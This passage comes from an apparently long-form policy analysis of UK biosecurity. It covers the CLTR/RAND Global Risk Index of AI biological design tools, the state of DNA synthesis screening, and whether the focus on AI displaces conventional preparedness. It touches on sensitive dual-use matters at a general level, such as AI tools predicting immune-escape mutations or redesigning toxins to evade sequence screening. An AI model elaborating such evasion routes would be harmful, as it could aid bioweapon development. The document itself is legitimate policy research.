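Tests can also spread dangerous knowledge. To find out whether a tool can perform a task that a weapon developer would need, testers have to specify the task and work out how to do it with the tool, and a record of that work could help an attacker. Halstead contrasts design tools with chatbots, which are mostly tested to see whether they will pass on things that experts already know. Testers of a design tool may have to find out whether it can produce something that nobody knows, such as the design of a deadlier virus. They could only confirm the answer by making the virus, which would be reckless even for the sake of safety.

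Assessment avoids most of these problems, and CLTR meant it to guide later testing. Suppose a review covers 20 types of tool and finds worrying claims about two of them. If published papers and expert advice are enough to resolve the concern about one type, officials don't need to test it. If they aren't enough for the other, a red team examines a few tools of that type under controlled conditions. The team's findings can then be used to build an automated test for future tools, and the team can use any surprising results from that test to decide where to look next. Smith and colleagues left open whether evaluations would ever be worth their cost and risk.

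However, this method may miss a harmful ability that nobody has looked for. Developers usually publish evidence that their tools do something useful, and a reviewer has to infer from this how well the tools would do something harmful. Halstead's version of the review also covers only tools that developers have already released. That is too late to prevent the release of an open-source tool, although the findings can still influence what happens to the next one. Halstead thinks governments should keep the results private, because even a summary of published work can spread harmful knowledge by drawing attention to the wrong things.

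### The Global Risk Index

CLTR and RAND Europe carried out a similar assessment themselves and published it in September 2025 as the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*. According to Zakaria, the team defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, viral vector design, vaccine design and experiment automation. They found 1,131 tools: 890 by searching the literature, 196 by asking experts and 45 through targeted searches. They judged that 367 of these might have capabilities at the frontier of the field, and from those they chose 57 to represent a range of tasks, designs and misuse-relevant capabilities.

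The team then gave each of the 57 tools a single score based on how relevant its capabilities were to misuse and how mature and available it was. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 tools as red, meaning high concern, and 15 as amber, meaning they need case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Some of the red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity.

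The 13 red tools are 23% of the 57, a figure that has been widely repeated. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift*, the University of Virginia commentary, gives it as the share of the highest-performing tools with high potential for misuse. The figure doesn't describe biological tools in general, because the team chose the 57 for their advanced capabilities and variety. Thirteen is about 1% of all 1,131 tools, but that is a minimum because nobody scored the other 1,074. Even among the 367 shortlisted tools, the true share could be higher or lower than 23%, because a team selecting for variety may leave out several tools similar to a red one or several similar to a harmless one.

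A red score is also only a reason to look harder at a tool, not proof that it can help to make a weapon. Zakaria presents the Index as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment, including red teaming. This is the sequence that CLTR had recommended in 2024. The Index supports CLTR's other premises more directly. The 1,131 tools came from 76 countries, and the 57 finalists from 24. More than 60% of the red tools were open source. According to the Virginia commentary, only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards, which left plenty of room for the research CLTR wanted.

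CLTR and RAND Europe did not publish the names of the 57 tools. This is defensible, since a public list of the most misusable tools would help attackers, but it made follow-up research harder. Manlangit and colleagues wanted to check which American and British rules apply to protein engineering tools, the category with the most red scores. Without the names, they had to assemble a substitute list from public databases. They linked 42 models to American institutions and 11 to British ones, but their list left out some influential tools, and they could not tell how closely it matched the original. They found no binding rule in either country that applies to an AI-generated protein design before someone tries to make it. Without the names, other scientists also cannot challenge a score or check later whether the developer of a red tool did anything about it.

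The Index went out of date faster than most policy research because most of its 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the team assessed them. A similar exercise two years later might cover a largely different set. RAND is now building a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which it intends to update continuously. Software will search for new tools, a specialised language model will process their technical descriptions, and experts will review the ones that look important. RAND plans to publish summaries on a website and share the detailed assessments only with trusted governments, which should make secrecy less of a problem for officials, though not for independent researchers. It also plans a calculator to help developers estimate the risk of their own tools and find suitable safeguards. If the Observatory works as planned, it will provide much of the regular assessment that CLTR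 asked for in 2024, but a research organisation will run it instead of the government.

### What the government did about the three proposals

The government's progress reports on the Biological Security Strategy contain little about biological tools. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025) records a "standing capability to evaluate how advanced AI could assist chemical and biological misuse", along with work to help companies address risks and set their own thresholds. The mention of companies and thresholds suggests that this work was mostly about frontier models, which CLTR thought were already getting attention. The science department, with help from an expert advisory panel, also made combining engineering biology with AI and automation one of its policy priorities.

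In its next report, published in July 2026, the UK Government cited the AI Security Institute's *Frontier Trends Report* of December 2025 and promised a second edition that would further assess what frontier models can do in biology. British officials had presented papers on AI risks to the Australia Group, in which countries coordinate export controls on materials that could be used in weapons. The government had also announced £115 million for defences against threats from AI, partly for using AI to improve biological security. The UK Health Security Agency now uses biological tools to study drug resistance in tuberculosis and to predict which strains of bird flu might jump to humans. These uses illustrate why CLTR didn't want clumsy restrictions.

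Neither report mentions a regular assessment of biological tools, research into safeguards for them or guidelines for their developers. The government says in both that it can't disclose some of its work for national security reasons, and an assessment naming dangerous tools is the kind of work it would keep secret. Secrecy doesn't explain the absence of guidelines, because developers would need to read them.

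The 2026 report includes a plan to "scope options to legislate", as soon as parliamentary time allows, to reduce misuse risks from "AI-enabled biological capabilities", which is broad enough to cover biological tools. If ministers legislate on these tools, they will have to decide which ones the law should apply to. The main public assessment they can draw on scored 57 tools in 2025.

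## Does attention to AI come at the expense of conventional biosecurity?

The Biological Security Strategy gave the government 15 outcomes to deliver, most of which had little to do with AI. Anyone who also asks ministers to address AI is competing for their time and money, so it matters whether CLTR wanted the government to act on AI-enabled biological risk now or to deal with it before other risks. Putting it first would deliberately lower the priority of other risks, which could also happen by accident if the government only agreed to act on it now.

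### What CLTR claimed

Sophie Rose of CLTR told the Lords Science and Technology Committee in April 2024 that her work had narrowed over the previous year to deliberate misuse, and that most of her team's work concerned either synthesis screening or the risks of combining AI with the life sciences.

How a think tank divides its time is weak evidence of what it thinks the government should do first, so the Centre's attention to AI doesn't necessarily mean it ranks AI near the top. Public health agencies already employed people to work on surveillance and vaccines, while hardly anyone was assessing biological tools. A small team could reasonably choose the neglected problem even if it thought conventional biosecurity was the bigger one.

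The rest of Rose's evidence supports this reading. She said the country relies on much the same abilities to respond to an outbreak whether it began naturally, by accident or through an attack. Strengthening the response therefore "covers all your possible pathways to harm", whereas each cause needs its own kind of prevention. She warned that cuts to public health can damage the response, praised the Strategy's promise to invest in surveillance, and wanted laboratories to report accidents and near misses more openly.

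When asked for her top three recommendations to the next government, she chose the capacity to assess risks across engineering biology, a stepwise approach to synthesis screening, and better oversight of research that could be misused. None is specific to AI. Her list also omits surveillance and vaccines, but the committee's inquiry was about engineering biology, so she wasn't ranking priorities across all of biosecurity.

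She also thought it was too early to regulate AI in this area, but she said yes when a peer asked whether screening, the older gap, should be mandatory.

CLTR's more recent output is similarly mixed. In July 2026, responding to the government's defence investment plan, it called threats from AI "one of the defining security challenges of our time". That is a strong statement, but it is about AI threats in general and presents them as one challenge among several. In autumn 2025 CLTR was looking for a researcher on microbial forensics, and that December it published an analysis of synthesis screening. On this evidence, CLTR treated AI misuse as a priority only in the first sense.

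### CLTR's requests, sorted

The table sorts CLTR's main requests by the threats they would help against. "Both" means a measure would help against an attacker who used AI and against at least one other threat, such as an attacker who didn't use AI or a natural outbreak.

| Useful against | What CLTR asked for | Where it asked |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled misuse only | Regular assessment of biological tools; research on safeguards for them; guidelines for their developers | Centre for Long-Term Resilience, March 2024 |
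| Other threats only | More open reporting of laboratory accidents and near misses, with a yearly audit | Rose's evidence to the Science and Technology Committee, April 2024 |
| Both | Targets and steady funding for the whole Strategy; better evidence on protection other than drugs and vaccines | Rose and colleagues, June 2023 |
| Both | Synthesis screening, eventually required by law | Nelson and Rose, November 2023 |
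| Both | Capacity to assess risks across engineering biology; oversight of research open to misuse | Rose's evidence to the Science and Technology Committee, April 2024 |

Most of the requests fall in the last group, though this count doesn't reflect their cost. The AI-only requests are probably among the cheaper ones, since they consist of literature reviews, research grants and written guidance, while equipping hospitals to look for unknown pathogens costs far more.

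### How synthesis screening works

Software compares each sequence a customer orders with a database of "sequences of concern", such as parts of dangerous viruses. If it finds a match, a specialist has to work out what the order could be used to make, which is often the expensive part. The supplier also asks whether the customer has a legitimate reason for the order and works somewhere that can handle the material safely. The supplier can then fill the order, ask more questions or refuse.

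Rose told the Lords that suppliers disagree about what counts as a sequence of concern and have no common standard for a legitimate customer. The American framework published the day before she spoke started with official lists of dangerous organisms and toxins. By October 2026 it was meant to cover sequences that make something more toxic, harmful or transmissible, even if they weren't listed. Rose said this was technically difficult.

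Screening belongs in the "both" group because it can stop an order whether the design came from an AI model or a published paper, though it does nothing about natural outbreaks. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* argues that screening matters more as AI spreads biological expertise, because it blocks a later step. AI may also make screening less reliable. Batalis's *AI and Biorisk*, a late-2023 explainer for Georgetown University, warns that a biological AI tool could redesign a toxin to work similarly without matching the listed sequence. Officials who care about screening for conventional reasons therefore have to pay some attention to AI.

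### What CLTR proposed and where the rules stand

In October 2023, the month of its report on AI and biological weapons, CLTR also ran a workshop on screening for the science department. Nelson and Rose published the results on 21 November and proposed four stages:

1. The government issues guidance on checking sequences and customers, and on reporting suspicious orders.
2. It provides shared resources, such as databases, so that suppliers don't bear the whole burden.
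3. It supports performance standards, test sets and red teaming to find out which screening methods work best.
4. It makes screening a legal requirement, with financial incentives to help suppliers comply.

The government took the first step in October 2024, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. The guidance covers everyone who supplies, uses or transfers synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop machines, but it is voluntary.

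CLTR kept pressing for screening with a December 2025 analysis of its costs and benefits for the UK. Nelson co-wrote the annexes, according to Twist Bioscience, a DNA manufacturer. *Competitive Compliance*, published two months later by the American think tank AEI, cites a UK analysis, probably the same one, that found about £3.50 of security benefits for every £1 spent. Such a ratio depends heavily on how likely an engineered pandemic is and how much screening would reduce that likelihood, and nobody knows either with much confidence.

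CLTR presented its analysis to officials and their advisory panel in January 2026, the minister Lord Vallance said in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026). He promised only to keep monitoring the voluntary screening guidance. DSIT and RAND Europe surveyed users of synthetic DNA about screening, and in July the UK Government said it would decide over the next 12 months whether to put the guidance into law. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), a Bloomberg story from August, reported that one option was to amend existing laws to require screening. The UK still has only voluntary guidance and no general legal duty to screen, three years after CLTR proposed its four stages.

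A law on British suppliers would have a limited effect. Piers Millett told the Lords that the UK has few such companies and that they were already discussing how to screen. Because British scientists can order from abroad, he thought it might matter more to require them to buy from companies that screen, perhaps as a condition of public research funding.

The United States chose this approach on 5 November 2026. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), citing an article in *Science*, reports that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers, who must check customers and orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days. They don't cover privately funded researchers, sequences shorter than 50 base pairs or the benchtop machines that laboratories already own.

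### The distraction objection

The objection that AI distracts from older problems is sound only if officials have limited time and money for biosecurity, work on AI uses some that would otherwise have gone to older gaps, and closing those gaps would reduce the danger more than work on AI does. If any of these claims is false, attention to AI hasn't made the country less safe by diverting resources.

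Budgets are limited, and they were before ministers worried about AI. Millett told the Lords that British funding for work with foreign scientists to stop them doing dangerous things "basically disappeared" between the 2018 and 2023 strategies. He understood that the funding had since returned, but couldn't say whether it would last.

Batalis makes a good case that the older gaps matter, pointing out that people can already cause biological harm without AI. High-school students learn to genetically engineer bacteria, university laboratories put introductory videos online, and published papers describe how experienced scientists recreate viruses. American rules on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous didn't clearly define which experiments they covered. A government that concentrated on chatbots would leave all of this unchanged.

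However, she warned against focusing "solely" on AI, which CLTR did not recommend. Two of her remedies, screening DNA orders and clarifying the rules on risky research, resemble Rose's recommendations, and she refers readers to Nelson and Rose's AI report for a fuller analysis of biological tools. She also limited her analysis to the tools available in autumn 2023. Later evidence that general-purpose models can guide users through parts of the risk chain makes AI a larger part of the problem than it was then, though it does not reduce the older gaps in conventional biosecurity.

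Millett said that officials have to know which pathogens normally circulate before they can notice an unusual one, and he was "disappointed" that the UK had not continued to invest in that kind of surveillance. He credited Rose's organisation with work on the subject. His comments are good evidence of a gap in surveillance, but he didn't blame AI for it, and in the same session he said that AI made screening more important.

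Even screening synthetic DNA can seem like a distraction from broader pandemic preparedness. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 quotes, considers screening necessary but only one measure among many. She wants more spending on vaccines, hospital readiness and other preparations for a pandemic of any origin. Her argument is hard to dismiss, because screening can only prevent attacks and accidents that involve synthetic DNA, while a well-prepared hospital helps in every outbreak.

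### The replies

The simplest reply is that much of the work on AI-enabled risk overlaps with conventional biosecurity, as the table shows. This is a good answer for screening and general response capacity, but not for the three AI-only requests, whose cost needs a separate justification.

Another reply, which has some evidence behind it, is that concern about AI can win support for older measures. Rose said that the American screening framework of April 2024 came out of President Biden's executive order on AI. In the UK, the foreword to the 2026 implementation report lists defence against AI-assisted threats as one focus of a new approach to surveillance, and most of that approach would be just as useful against bird flu. But AI wasn't the only source of support. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the American momentum to concern about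 national security in both parties, industry support and biosecurity incidents. This wider support is useful because a measure that depends entirely on worry about AI could lose its backing when the worry fades.

Rose also compared biosecurity funding to an insurance policy. Suppose a preventive measure costs £10 million a year (an invented figure). It pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of a pandemic as expensive as COVID-19 (£376 billion, on the Strategy's estimate) by

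£10 million ÷ £376 billion ≈ 0.00003

or about 1 in 38,000. This is a strong argument for spending on prevention in general. But it applies equally to wastewater testing, vaccine research and the assessment of biological tools, so it can't show which of them should get the next £10 million. To decide that, officials would need to know how much each measure lowers the risk, and for rare events they can't simply observe it.

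### What the government delivered

If attention to AI had been crowding out conventional biosecurity, the measures furthest from AI would probably have suffered most. The government's two implementation reports don't show this pattern, although the government was reporting on its own work.

Surveillance has improved, but more slowly than planned. One project sequences samples from patients with severe respiratory illness and identifies a pathogen in seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests. In 2025 the UK Government said it would expand the project from 10 NHS trusts to as many as 30. A year later it reported 18 sites, and it now hopes to finish the expansion by mid-2027. Officials also set up wastewater sampling at 31 sites. Fourteen departments and agencies now use the Biothreats Radar, which helped during a hantavirus outbreak in 2026.

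This is some progress towards the baseline Millett wanted. Eight large NHS hospital sites now send data to a national platform, which analysed about 900 samples over the winter of 2025–26. The pilot is useful, but 900 samples are far too few to show what normally circulates in a country of nearly 70 million people.

Laboratories received the largest sums. The government announced more than £1.83 billion for a network of national biosecurity centres, including £1 billion for the animal health laboratories at Weybridge and £580 million for the defence laboratory at Porton Down. Little of this work is finished. By July 2026, Weybridge had a main contractor and some interim building work, while the UK Health Security Agency's planned site in Harlow was awaiting final approval of its business case. Neither implementation report mentions the more open reporting of laboratory accidents that Rose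 had requested, which would cost very little by comparison.

Moderna opened a vaccine research and manufacturing centre in Oxfordshire in September 2025, and a large trial of a bird flu vaccine began in April 2026. The government published a pandemic preparedness strategy in March 2026, backed by about £1 billion, after holding the largest pandemic exercise in British history.

Screening made the least progress of the four, although it has the closest connection to AI. This fits poorly with a simple version of the distraction objection, and also with the reply that concern about AI builds support for older measures, since several years of such concern had not yet produced a British screening law.

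Competition for staff is more plausible than competition for money. By 2025 the priorities of the science department's advisory panel on responsible innovation included screening, AI and the security of biological data, so the same officials and experts probably had to divide their time between them. Government restructuring can also disrupt this work. In 2024 Millett said the officials who supported the panel would probably stay in place unless there was a major restructuring. The Star reported that the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, disbanded the technology department in 2026.

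### Whether the spending figures show displacement

No published figures show money moving from conventional biosecurity to AI. In the UK Government's July 2026 report, the laboratory network and the pandemic strategy together come to about £2.83 billion. The £115 million for defences against AI threats, only part of which is for biology, is equal to

£115 million ÷ £2,830 million ≈ 4%

of those two items. This is only a rough comparison of scale. The announcements cover different periods, some of the money may not be new, and the £115 million leaves out other government spending on AI safety.

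Showing displacement would require yearly budgets in which conventional programmes shrank, or grew less than planned, as AI programmes expanded, and evidence that the AI expansion was the cause. The government has assessed all its biosecurity spending in detail, according to the 2025 implementation report, but the report gives no figures from that assessment. There is also no obvious later figure to compare with the "more than £1.5 billion" a year that ministers quoted in 2023. Small-scale displacement could therefore have happened without being visible to anyone outside government.

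The newest large commitment is hard to classify as either AI or conventional spending. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), published on 24 October, announces £100 million of government money for a non-profit laboratory. The laboratory's first tasks are to detect emerging threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, which are conventional aims pursued with AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more, but as credits and access to models rather than cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). The companies' contribution couldn't have paid for nurses or hospital sequencing machines, so accepting it didn't take money away from them.

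By contrast, ministers could have spent the £100 million of public money on something else. The respiratory sequencing project, for example, still had 12 sites to add at the time of the announcement. The laboratory may prove the better investment, but the government has not published a comparison.
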